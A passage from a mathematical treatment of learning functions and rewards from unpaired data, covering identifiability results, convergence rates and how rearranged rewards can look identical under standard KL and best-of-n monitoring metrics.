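where the left side is the average prediction difference, with exponent p, and the right side is the Wasserstein distance with the same exponent. The Wasserstein distance compares values of equal rank, and for two non-decreasing functions those values come from the same input.

The method needs enormous amounts of data, and Rigollet and Weed prove that no other method can do much better. With pairs, the worst-case error shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of observations. Without pairs it shrinks like ln ln n / ln n. Leaving out the constants, which differ between the two problems:

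| Observations | With pairs | Without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.280 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.146 |

The last column does not reach 0.1 until n is around 3 × 10¹⁵. Recovering f requires removing the noise from the output distribution (deconvolution). Normal noise blurs fine detail so much that two quite different distributions become nearly indistinguishable if enough of their moments agree. The lower bound holds even for standard normal noise.

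The learner must also know how the noise is distributed. In an example from Balabdaoui, Doss and Durot with standard normal inputs, the function 2x with noise of variance 1 and the function x with noise of variance 4 both produce normal outputs with variance 5. Rigollet and Weed point out that without knowing the noise distribution, we could not rule out that f is zero everywhere and all the variation in y is noise. Balabdaoui, Doss and Durot suggest estimating the noise distribution separately, for instance from longitudinal data, as they do with a US survey of consumer spending.

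### Linear functions

When the inputs are independent standard normals, the coefficients of a linear function β₁X₁ + … + β_dX_d that match the output distribution form a circle for two inputs and a sphere for three or more. Balabdaoui and colleagues prove the same for any spherically symmetric input distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a ball. If the normal inputs have non-zero means, the coefficients must also satisfy one linear equation, because the mean of the output must match. With two inputs, at most two candidates remain, but with three or more there are usually still infinitely many.

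Independent inputs that are not normal constrain the coefficients much more, and cumulants explain why. These are numbers computed from a distribution's moments, the first being the mean and the second the variance, and they add up when we add independent variables. If the inputs are independent and share a distribution whose r-th cumulant is κ_r, the r-th cumulant of the output is

κ_r(β₁ʳ + … + β_dʳ).

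For a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third onwards is zero, so these cumulants add no further equations. Suppose instead that the two inputs are independent and uniform with mean 0 and variance 1, so that each has fourth cumulant −6/5, and that the true coefficients are (1, 1). Coefficients that match the output distribution must satisfy β₁² + β₂² = 2, as before, and also β₁⁴ + β₂⁴ = 2. Squaring the first equation and subtracting the second gives β₁²β₂² = 1, so both squares equal 1. This leaves only four points of the circle, (±1, ±1), and all four give the same output distribution because the inputs are symmetric about zero.

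Balabdaoui and colleagues recall the general theorem, which Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939. If the inputs are independent, share a non-normal distribution and have finite moments of every order, then the output distribution determines the coefficients up to their order and signs. The theorem fails without the moment condition. For example, a weighted sum of independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy, and its scale depends only on |β₁| + … + |β_d|, so infinitely many coefficient vectors give the same output distribution.

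Uniqueness is harder to guarantee when the inputs have different distributions, because one input may have the same distribution as a sum of others. If X₁ and X₂ are exponential with mean 1 and X₃ has the gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, all independent, then X₃ has the same distribution as X₁ + X₂. The coefficients (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) therefore fit equally well, although the two functions use entirely different inputs. Balabdaoui and colleagues prove full uniqueness in one such setting, where one input is normal with non-zero mean and the others are gamma variables. They also require that no two different groups of gamma inputs have the same total shape, which excludes the example above because X₁ and X₂ are gamma variables with shape 1. They conjecture that, once such coincidences are excluded, uniqueness up to order and signs holds much more widely for independent inputs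 of unit variance, with at most one of them normal.

Observing several outputs of the same input together narrows down the function much more than observing each one separately. A theorem from independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, applies to two or more linear outputs of independent non-normal inputs. If no input's coefficients across the outputs are a multiple of another input's, the joint output distribution determines all the coefficients up to the order and signs of the inputs. In an example by Balabdaoui and colleagues, X₁, X₂ and X₃ are exponential, X₄ is gamma with shape 2, and the outputs are X₁ + X₂, X₂ + X₃ and X₃ + X₄. The first output has the same distribution as X₄, so its distribution alone can't distinguish the two. The joint distribution rules out X₄ because the first output is correlated with the second and X₄ is not.

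When the coefficients are not unique, collecting more data does not determine which ones are correct. In *Deconvolution in unlinked linear models*, Balabdaoui, Di Noia and Durot (2026) prove that a least-squares estimator gets ever closer to the set of coefficient vectors that fit, but it need not settle on one of them. All these vectors give the same distribution of noise-free outputs, and under some technical conditions the error in estimating this distribution shrinks like n^(−1/2), however smooth the noise. We could therefore know the distribution of noise-free outputs to three decimal places and still not know whether an input has a positive or a negative effect.

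### Several input distributions

A rearrangement of the inputs that preserves one distribution usually changes another. If we observe the outputs of the same f for two input distributions, with densities p and q, the rearrangement has to preserve both distributions.

Let S be an invertible, differentiable map that preserves p and q, both positive everywhere. Near x, S stretches volume by a factor |det DS(x)|. Preserving the two densities therefore means

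p(x) = p(S(x))·|det DS(x)| and q(x) = q(S(x))·|det DS(x)|.

The stretching factor depends on S alone, so it is the same in both equations. Dividing one by the other cancels it:

p(x)/q(x) = p(S(x))/q(S(x)).

Let q = r·p, where r is the density ratio. Because S preserves p, it carries r·p to (r∘S⁻¹)·p. Because S also preserves q, the result must equal r·p, so r and r∘S⁻¹ agree almost everywhere. S can therefore move a point only to another point with the same density ratio, even if S cuts up the space and rearranges the pieces.

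If two invertible functions f and g give the same output distributions for both input distributions p and q, then S = g⁻¹∘f preserves p and q. When no two points have the same ratio q(x)/p(x), S must be the identity, so f = g. For example, let p be uniform on [0,1] and let q(x) = 2x. The ratio is 2x, which takes a different value at every point, so the two output distributions determine any invertible function on the interval. If instead q(x) = 6x(1 − x), the points x and 1 − x have the same ratio, and the reflection x → 1 − x preserves both p and q, so f and g can differ by this reflection.

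A non-invertible function cannot match an invertible f here either, provided that the ratio p/q takes a different value at every input and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q is finite. An invertible f leaves this divergence unchanged, but a function that merges inputs with different ratios lowers it, so such a function cannot produce both of f's output distributions. For example, the doubling map gives the same output distribution as f(x) = x on uniform inputs, but it turns the density 2x into y + 1/2 instead of 2y.

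When inputs have two or more dimensions, a single ratio is not enough, because many points share each value. If p is uniform on the unit square and q(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁, then S can still send x₂ to 1 − x₂. More distributions supply more ratios. In *On the Unique Recovery of Transport Maps and Vector Fields*, Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang (2026) prove that more than 2d + 1 generic positive densities uniquely determine a diffeomorphism (a smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse) between compact d-dimensional spaces. Four densities therefore suffice on a closed curve, and six on a closed surface.

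The proof divides the first m − 1 densities by the last one, giving each point a list of m − 1 ratios. Since f must preserve the whole list, the remaining step is to show that no two points have the same one. Whitney's embedding theorem guarantees this for almost any choice of at least 2d + 1 smooth functions. For example, a closed curve in a plane may cross itself, and small changes may not remove the crossing, but in three-dimensional space a slight push separates the two strands. A curve has d = 1, so three ratios are enough, and they require four densities.

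"Generic" means that the suitable collections of densities form an open and dense set: a small change doesn't spoil a suitable collection, and an arbitrarily small change can repair an unsuitable one. The distributions in an application may still be unsuitable. Spherical Gaussians centred on the same point are an extreme case, since every rotation about that point preserves all of them, however many there are. With different centres, fewer distributions than the theorem asks for can be enough. Take three Gaussians in the plane with unit variance and centres (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The logarithms of the second and third densities divided by the first are x₁ − 1/2 and x₂ − 1/2, which determine the point completely. (Gaussians on the whole plane fall outside the theorem's compact setting, but the ratio argument applies to them unchanged.)

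Sometimes the distributions come from watching one population change over time. Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang prove a version for this case, in which a fixed map h carries each density to the next and we observe enough successive densities. Their theorem also requires a condition on the first density and h. A population in equilibrium fails this condition because its densities are all identical, so every ratio of densities is 1.

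The theorem also implies that, for suitable densities ρ₁, …, ρ_m, the sum of the distances between f_#ρ_j and g_#ρ_j is zero only when f = g. This sum can therefore be used to measure error. But Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang leave open how it relates to ordinary distances between functions, so we can't yet conclude that a map that nearly matches all the distributions is close to the true function.

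Shrestha and Fu applied the same idea to translation between unpaired collections of images in 2024. In their method, diversified distribution matching, each item in both collections carries a label u, such as a category or an attribute. The learner looks for one invertible function that, for every label, matches the distribution of items with that label in one collection to the distribution of items with the same label in the other. Shrestha and colleagues explain that a rearrangement is less and less likely to preserve all these distributions at once as they become more numerous and diverse. By the ratio argument, a rearrangement that preserves them all could move an image only to one with the same relative likelihood of every label. The identifiability result does not depend on a particular training method, and *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) extends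 the criterion from adversarial networks to flow matching, which learns a gradual transformation of one distribution into the other.

Labels can be too coarse to make the function unique. In the four-state example, if we learn that A and B have the rewards 0 and 1 in some order, and C and D have 2 and 3, the 24 matches are reduced to four. We would need finer or overlapping groups to rule out more. The main drawback is that every item needs a label. Shrestha and colleagues mention the study of single cells as they develop, where it is unclear what could serve as a label.

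### Known outputs at a few inputs

An anchor is an input whose correct output we know. It rules out every function that gives a different output for that input. Suppose ten equally likely inputs have ten distinct output values. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign the values to the inputs, and three anchors reduce this to 7! = 5,040. Guaranteeing a unique function takes nine anchors, since only one value is then left for the tenth input.

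For continuous inputs, no finite number of anchors is enough by itself to make the function unique. If the inputs are uniform on the unit square, we can choose a small disc that contains no anchor and rotate the points inside it about its centre, by an angle that falls smoothly to zero at the edge, while leaving all other points fixed. This map is smooth and invertible, preserves area, and moves none of the anchors. Applying it before the true function gives another function that matches the output distribution exactly and is correct at every anchor.

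In one dimension, by contrast, if f is smooth and invertible, the only other smooth invertible function with the same output distribution is the quantile flip described earlier. The two functions agree only at the median, so an anchor at any other point distinguishes them. The 2026 theorem of Shrestha and colleagues extends this to many dimensions by assuming that each input coordinate affects only some of the outputs.

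The assumption concerns the Jacobian of the true function g*, the matrix of partial derivatives whose entry in row i and column j is zero when input coordinate j has no influence on output i. For every input coordinate, there must be a group of outputs whose only shared input is that coordinate. Suppose that y₁ depends on x₁ and x₂, y₂ on x₂ and x₃, and y₃ on x₃ and x₁. Then y₁ and y₃ share only x₁, y₁ and y₂ share only x₂, and y₂ and y₃ share only x₃. If every output depended on all three inputs, every group of outputs would share all three, and the assumption would fail.

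The learner then looks for an invertible function g that matches the output distribution, is correct at the anchor, and has as few non-zero entries in its Jacobian as possible, on average over the inputs. Under a further regularity condition, that the derivatives vary enough from place to place, g equals g* almost everywhere with probability one. A linear map in which some output depends on several inputs fails this condition because its derivatives are the same everywhere.

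The first kind of extra information is sparsity, meaning that each output depends on only a few inputs. Twisting a disc, as in the counterexample above, mixes coordinates, which tends to make outputs depend on more inputs. A result by Zheng and colleagues on separating mixed signals implies that the sparsest solutions can differ from g* only in limited ways. If y = g*(x), then applying the inverse of such a solution to y gives h(Πx), where Π reorders the coordinates of x and h transforms each coordinate separately.

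Since g also matches the output distribution, h(Πx) must have the same distribution as x, so each h_i must turn the distribution of one input coordinate into that of another. As in one dimension, at most two smooth invertible maps can do this for each coordinate. The D coordinates can be ordered in D! ways, so at most 2ᴰ × D! candidates remain, or about 3.7 billion for ten coordinates.

Finally, a candidate survives only if the anchor x⁰ satisfies x⁰ = h(Πx⁰). If the candidate keeps the coordinates in order but flips one of them, this holds only when that coordinate of x⁰ is at its median. If the candidate swaps two coordinates, one of them must be an exact function of the other at x⁰. When the inputs have a density, both events have probability zero, so a randomly drawn anchor eliminates every candidate except g*.

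In the sparse problem, one anchor can thus remove billions of candidates, because each wrong candidate is wrong almost everywhere and almost any anchor rules it out. In the example with ten values, one anchor removes only nine tenths of the 3,628,800 assignments, because a tenth of them are correct at any given input. The number of candidates therefore matters less than how often each agrees with the true function. Most of the narrowing in the sparse problem comes from the assumptions, which reduce an infinite match set to a finite list of such candidates.

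Measurements are never exact, so an anchor close to a median may not be enough in practice. Shrestha and colleagues recommend up to ten anchors for images of 128 × 128 pixels. They argue that sparsity is plausible for images because in many transformations each part of the new image depends on only a small part of the old one. The learner can't check this assumption from unpaired images.

### Comparisons between outputs

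A complete ranking of the inputs by their outputs contains no values, but it shows where each value in the output distribution belongs. If there are no ties, let R(x) be the share of inputs whose output is at most f(x). Then

f(x) = F_ν⁻¹(R(x)).

This is the formula for an increasing function with R(x) in place of F_μ(x). It needs no assumption about the shape of f, and x can be anything we can rank. In the four-state example, knowing that the rewards increase from A to D reduces the 24 matches to one.

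One comparison between two of ten inputs leaves half of the 3,628,800 possible assignments, while one anchor leaves a tenth. Because each comparison has only two possible answers, identifying a single assignment takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, compared with nine anchors. But comparisons may be much easier to obtain. Xu and colleagues suggest that people who won't state their salary may still be willing to say which of two people earns more.

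Xu and colleagues ask what a limited number of random comparisons can achieve when the outputs contain noise. In their set-up, we draw two people independently and learn only which has the higher Y. Someone with output Y beats a random opponent with probability F_Y(Y), where F_Y is the cumulative distribution of the outputs, so people with high outputs appear more often among the winners. For any prediction function h,

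average of h over winners = 2·E[F_Y(Y)·h(X)].

When Y is uniform on [0,1], F_Y(Y) equals Y, so half the winners' average prediction equals E[Y·h(X)], the one term of the squared error that we could not estimate from unpaired data. We can therefore estimate the squared error of any h without paired data, and we need to record only the winner of each comparison. Xu and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest estimated error approaches the best model in its class, with an excess error that shrinks like 1/√n_U + 1/√n_R for n_U unlabelled inputs and n_R comparisons. Percentile outputs, such as an applicant's position in a population of credit scores, are always uniform.

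For other output distributions, Xu and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may not determine the average output for each input. For example, suppose two occupations, A and B, are equally common, and a quarter of all workers earn each of £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 and £100,000. In the first case, half the workers in A earn £10,000 and half earn £100,000, while half of those in B earn £20,000 and half earn £30,000. In the second case, the two occupations' salaries are swapped. In both cases, a random worker from A earns more than a random worker from B half the time, so the comparison data are the same. But the average salary in A is £55,000 in the first case and £25,000 in the second. If the top salary were £40,000 instead, the salary levels would be evenly spaced and the average in A would be £25,000 in both cases, consistent with the result for uniform outputs.

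This doesn't contradict the ranking formula. Comparisons determine the average percentile of the outputs that belong to each x. Without noise, each x has one output, so its percentile and the output distribution give its value. With noise, the average percentile doesn't generally determine the average value. Xu and colleagues also analyse a method that learns percentiles and then converts them into values. If the noise never exceeds σ and the density of Y lies between positive bounds p and P, the squared error due to this conversion is at most (Pσ/p)², which approaches zero as σ does.

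They also tested both methods with linear models on nine standard datasets, using 5,000 comparisons for each. The method that estimates the squared error directly had errors within 8 per cent of those of ordinary regression on paired data for eight datasets, and within about 20 per cent for the ninth, a housing dataset. Ranking the inputs and then assigning values by rank gave errors 2.7 to 18 times those of ordinary regression. The first method's results are encouraging, but the smaller datasets had many comparisons per entry. The housing data contain only 404 entries, so each appeared in about 25 comparisons on average. Restricting the models to linear functions also ruled out most of the match set before any comparisons were used.

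## Derivations for rewards with the same distribution and different behaviour

Once a reward has been learned, someone usually optimises it. Many systems start from a reference policy π₀, the distribution over outcomes before any optimisation, and shift probability towards outcomes with higher learned reward. For a language model, π₀ describes the answers it gives before training on preferences. During the shift, developers commonly track the average learned reward and the distance from π₀. Both are the same whether the learned reward is correct or only a rearrangement of the true one, so developers cannot use them to detect a rearrangement.

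### Learned reward and KL divergence

The usual measure of distance between the new policy π and the reference policy π₀ is again the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[log(π(x)/π₀(x))]. If π₀ is uniform and π is uniform over a tenth of the same outcomes, each outcome in that tenth is ten times as probable under π as under π₀, so the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

Suppose we choose π to maximise E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where r is the learned reward and β > 0 sets the price of moving away from π₀. The best policy is

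π_r(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, with Z = E_π₀[exp(r/β)].

Solving the formula for r gives r(x) = β log(π_r(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β·KL(π‖π_r), which is largest when π = π_r. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier to prove the result for finitely many outcomes and a uniform π₀.

Now let ρ = r_#π₀ be the distribution of the learned reward under the reference policy. The average learned reward after optimisation is

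E_π[r] = E_π₀[r·exp(r/β)]/E_π₀[exp(r/β)] = ∫ y·exp(y/β) dρ(y) / ∫ exp(y/β) dρ(y),

and the divergence is

KL(π_r‖π₀) = E_π[r]/β − log ∫ exp(y/β) dρ(y).

Neither formula contains the outcomes x. Two rewards with the same distribution under π₀ therefore give the same learned reward and the same KL divergence at every β. They also give the same histogram of learned rewards after optimisation, because the ratio π_r(x)/π₀(x) depends on x only through r(x). For the same reason, replacing KL with another divergence computed from this ratio would not distinguish the two rewards.

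In the four-state example with β = 1 and π₀ uniform, each of the 24 rewards gives an average learned reward of 2.49 and a divergence of 0.44. The average true reward is 2.49 if the learned reward is correct and 0.51 if it is reversed. Its mean over all 24 learned rewards is 1.5, the same as π₀ achieves without optimisation.

Developers often plot learned reward against KL divergence as β falls. For a bounded reward, a complete curve measured without error contains the same information as the output distribution ρ. Let t = 1/β and K(t) = log ∫ exp(ty) dρ(y). The learned reward is K′(t) and the divergence is tK′(t) − K(t), so wherever the curve is smooth, the divergence rises at a rate of t per unit of learned reward. We can therefore read t off the slope and recover K′ and then K, which determines ρ.

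The average true reward r* after optimisation is E_π₀[r*·exp(r/β)]/Z, which depends on how r* and r vary together. For large β it is approximately

E_π₀[r*] + Cov(r*, r)/β.

The covariance contains the average product E[r*·r], so the earlier bounds on that product imply that true reward over the match set is highest when r = r* and lowest when r reverses the order of the outcomes.

The derivation assumes a single choice, such as a complete answer to one prompt. A language model has a different reference distribution for each prompt, so a rearrangement doesn't change the two numbers if it preserves each prompt's reward distribution, but moving high scores from one prompt to another can change them. For sequences of decisions, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the corresponding policy, in which the exponent contains the expected value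 of all later steps as well as the immediate reward. If the results of actions are deterministic, we can treat a whole sequence as one outcome and its total reward as r. This doesn't work in general if results are random, because the policy doesn't control which result follows an action.

### Best-of-n selection

A simpler way to optimise a reward is to draw n outcomes from π₀ and keep the one with the highest learned reward. As *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) notes, the resulting reward is the maximum of n independent draws from the reward distribution ρ. For a given n, its average depends only on ρ, so the average learned reward is again the same for every rearrangement.

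The KL divergence depends on even less. Suppose ρ is atomless, and let u be the share of reference outcomes whose learned reward is below that of x. The selection makes x more probable by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. Under π₀, u is uniform on [0,1], so

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 1.84. The selected outcome has a higher learned reward than a fresh draw from π₀ with probability n/(n+1), which is 94 per cent for n = 16. Neither figure depends on the reward, so both would be the same if the learned reward were noise, or the true reward with its sign reversed. In the reversed case, the selected outcome has a higher true reward than the fresh draw only 6 per cent of the time.

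When outcomes can tie, the formula for the divergence is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) has an example where the exact value is log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. We get this value from two equally likely outcomes with different rewards, because the worse one is selected only if all n draws produce it. The exact divergence here never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Even with ties, the exact divergence depends only on ρ if we break ties at random.

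Best-of-n also selects the same outcome, with the same true reward, after any strictly increasing transformation of the reward, because the outcome with the highest r also has the highest r³ and exp(r). The exponential policy is more sensitive to these transformations. Adding a constant to r has no effect, and doubling r has the same effect as halving β, but replacing r with r³ generally gives a policy that no choice of β could produce from r.

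Increasing transformations change the distribution of the learned reward without changing how best-of-n behaves, while rearrangements change its behaviour and leave the distribution the same. Someone who monitors that distribution could therefore worry about a harmless change of scale and miss a complete reversal of the ranking.

### A rotated reward

Let each outcome be a point x = (x₁, x₂) in the plane, and let π₀ be the standard normal distribution N(0, I). The true reward is x₁ and the learned reward is

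r_θ(x) = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ.

This is the true reward after a rotation of the plane by θ. Rotations preserve π₀, so every r_θ has a standard normal distribution and a distributional loss of zero.

Write w = (cos θ, sin θ), so that r_θ(x) = x·w. The optimised policy has density proportional to

exp(−|x|²/2 + x·w/β),

and completing the square turns this into a normal distribution with the same spread and centre w/β. With β = 0.5, the centre lies two units from the origin in the direction of w. The average learned reward is therefore 2. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with identity covariance is half the squared distance between their centres, which here is 2²/2 = 2. The average true reward is the first coordinate of the centre, 2 cos θ.

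| θ | Learned reward | KL | True reward | True reward, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.77 |
| 60° | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 90° | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 2 | 2 | −2 | −1.77 |

Best-of-16 has a learned reward of 1.77 and a divergence of 1.84 in every row. The exponential policy reaches a learned reward of 1.92 at the same divergence, so it is slightly more efficient, but the angle affects both methods in the same way.

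For other values of β, the learned reward is 1/β, the divergence is 1/(2β²) and the true reward is cos θ/β. At θ = 180°, stronger optimisation (smaller β) therefore raises the learned reward and lowers the true reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites an empirical finding that, with a true reward model, improvement grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. In the rotated example, the learned reward equals √(2·KL) for every θ, so a learner cannot infer the angle from seeing the expected square-root curve.

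In more dimensions, a learner that picks a direction at random is unlikely to pick the true one or its opposite. The correlation between a random direction and the true one is typically about 1/√d in size, positive or negative, which is about 0.1 when d = 100. Optimising a rearranged reward of this kind would therefore usually have little effect on the true reward and would rarely lower it much.

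Very little paired information is needed to detect the problem. The true reward of outcomes from the optimised policy has standard deviation 1, so its average over 25 outcomes has a standard error of 0.2. This is small enough to distinguish an average true reward of 2 from an average of 1 or 0, but someone has to evaluate those 25 outcomes by the true reward.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Other kinds of reward data are also consistent with more than one reward, but the consequences are much milder. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even when the data are unlimited. In their setting, an agent in state s takes action a, moves to state s′ with a probability set by the environment, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Each step's reward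 is weighted by a further factor of γ, the discount factor, so the return of a trajectory is the sum of γᵗ times the reward at step t.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Every change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The choice probabilities of a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping, and redistribution between the possible next states |
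| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | The same, and the scale of the reward |

The noisily rational expert takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value. Its behaviour reveals more about the reward than a perfect expert's, because the frequency of each mistake depends on how much value the mistake loses. The same is true of comparisons. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, the log-odds of preferring one fragment to another are proportional to the difference in their returns. If annotators prefer a certain step to an empty fragment 73 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 1, and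 dividing by the constant of proportionality, if we know it, gives the exact reward for the step.

Noiseless comparisons show only the order of outcomes. Suppose a sure outcome is worth 4 and the alternative is an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble is better because it averages 5. Changing the 4 to 6 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but makes the sure outcome better. Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons are not enough to compute an optimal policy in random environments.

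Potential shaping is the most important entry in the table. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state, zero for terminal states, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

After discounting, the γΦ(s′) term from each step of the return cancels the −Φ(s) term from the next. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This changes the return of every trajectory from s₀ by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same.

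For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 can reach the end through a or b. The third column shows the rewards after shaping with Φ(start) = 2, Φ(a) = 0 and Φ(b) = 10. The last column instead shows the rewards after being swapped between the two routes.

| | True reward | After potential shaping | After rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → a | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| a → end | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| start → b | 4 | 11 | 0 |
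| b → end | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| Return through a | 9 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Return through b | 7.6 | 5.6 | 9 |
| Best route | a | a | b |

Shaping changes three of the four rewards but does not affect the choice of route. If the four transitions are equally likely in the data, a distribution-matching learner would reject the shaped reward, since its values −6 and 11 never occur among the true rewards. It would accept the rearranged reward, which leads to the wrong route.

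Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, positive linear scaling is the only other change guaranteed to do so. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result by showing that, even with some kinds of partial knowledge about the environment, no other additive change is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies.

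The guarantee requires the same discounting, because the terms no longer cancel with a different discount factor. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate find that demonstrations from agents that discount hyperbolically, as people seem to, are generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

Redistribution, the other ambiguity that remains with a noisily rational expert, is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with probability 1/2, with reward 0 in the first and 10 in the second. Swapping the rewards leaves the expected reward at 5, so the expert behaves identically. If the first state later becomes nine times as likely as the second, the expected reward is 1 with the original rewards and 9 with the swapped ones. Skalse and colleagues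 prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward learned from such data can imply any expected reward in the new environment. This result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state.

### Whether a use tolerates an ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues propose that a use of the reward tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result in that use. For example, computing an optimal policy tolerates the ambiguity due to potential shaping. We can apply the same test when the data are only the distribution of rewards under π₀.

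Under the exponential policy, two rewards r₁ and r₂ with the same distribution have the same Z. If they also lead to the same policy π, then r₁(x) = β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z = r₂(x) for almost every x under π₀. So different members of the match set always lead to different policies, and the test fails for every such pair.

Matching the distribution of rewards is enough to identify the single best outcome in special cases. If three outcomes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three distinct rewards occur with those same probabilities, there is only one way to assign the rewards to the outcomes. But if the outcomes are equally likely, some permutation changes the set of best outcomes unless all rewards are equal. Redistribution is a partial exception for sequential problems. Swapping the rewards of two equally likely results of one action rearranges the rewards without changing the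 best behaviour in the original environment, because the agent cannot choose between those results.

Some quantities depend only on the distribution of the true reward, so a rearrangement that preserves the distribution doesn't change them. By the formulas above, one is the highest true reward that any policy could achieve at a given KL divergence. Another is the share of reference outcomes that fall below a safety threshold. A developer who knows the distribution can therefore estimate how much optimisation could gain, even without knowing which outcomes to favour.

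Demonstrations complement the reward distribution. If an expert follows the exponential policy for the true reward r*, the demonstrations determine r* up to an additive constant, because r*(x) = β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. (In a one-step problem with a single starting state, potential shaping also amounts to adding a constant.) If β is unknown, the scale is also undetermined. The mean of the true reward's distribution then fixes the constant, and its variance fixes the scale. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever neither source is at least as informative as the other. Noiseless comparisons of all outcomes similarly complement the distribution, as in the earlier formula that combines a ranking with the output distribution.

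In the rotated example, an expert who optimises x₁ with β = 0.5 produces outcomes centred on (2, 0). The average of 100 such demonstrations gives the reward's direction to within about 3 degrees, while unlimited data on the distribution of rewards leave every angle possible. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks like 1/n with n demonstrations, if the error measure ignores directions the demonstrations cannot identify.

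These results require the data to come from the process the learner assumes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or noisily rational in exactly the assumed way, so real data could add error to the remaining ambiguity. But even an imperfect expert's demonstrations link actions to rewards, which the distribution of rewards does not.

### Good and bad samples without pairs

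Some methods for training language models on preferences also use distributions of scores. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Alignment via Optimal Transport for learning from a collection of good answers and a collection of bad answers, which need not answer the same prompts. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used alternative, needs a good and a bad answer to each prompt.

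The method scores an answer y to a prompt x by how much more likely training has made it:

s(x, y) = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

The aim is for the scores of good answers to dominate those of bad answers, meaning that every quantile is at least as high. The median good score should be at least the median bad score, and likewise for every other percentile. If Q₊ and Q₋ are the quantile functions of the two sets of scores, the training loss is

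∫₀¹ h(Q₊(t) − Q₋(t)) dt,

where h penalises quantiles at which the good scores are too low. One choice is h(z) = log(1 + exp(−bz)), where b is a positive constant. As with the Wasserstein distance, we compute it by sorting both batches of scores and comparing entries of the same rank.

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the distributions of good and bad prompt–answer pairs. The loss depends only on s_#μ₊ and s_#μ₋, so a rearrangement that preserves both μ₊ and μ₋ does not change the loss. By the density-ratio argument, such a rearrangement can move an answer only to another with the same ratio of probability under μ₊ to probability under μ₋. If the good and bad collections are equally large, this ratio is the odds that the answer is good. The rearrangement therefore cannot exchange an answer that raters usually accept with one that they usually reject.

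If raters always accept some answers and always reject the rest, we can exchange scores among the good answers, and among the bad ones, as long as each exchange preserves the probabilities in its own collection. Because s comes from a policy, the average of exp(s) over reference answers must also equal 1 for each prompt. Exchanging the scores of two answers to the same prompt that are equally likely under π₀ leaves this average unchanged. Other exchanges require changing the policy's probabilities for answers outside the two collections.

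Suppose a prompt has four possible answers A, B, C and D, equally likely under π₀, with true rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. Raters reject A and B and accept C and D, and each collection contains its two answers equally often. A trained policy gives the four answers probabilities 0.03, 0.07, 0.30 and 0.60, for an average true reward of 2.47. Exchanging the probabilities of C and D leaves the loss unchanged and lowers the average to 2.17. Exchanging those of A and B as well lowers it to 2.13. All three averages are well above the reference policy's 1.5. If every rearrangement left the loss unchanged, the average could fall to 0.53. The two labelled collections therefore prevent the worst errors in this example, but they do not determine which accepted answer is better.

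Exchanges between prompts can be more damaging. Suppose two prompts are equally common, with the following scores.

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 2.0 | 0 |

The sorted good scores are 0.5 and 2.0 and the sorted bad scores are 0 and 1.5, so the good scores dominate by 0.5 at every rank. Yet for prompt 1, training raised the probability of the bad answer by a larger factor than it did for the good answer. Swapping the two bad scores would give the right preference for both prompts without changing the loss. A loss that compares answers to the same prompt would be lower for the swapped scores.

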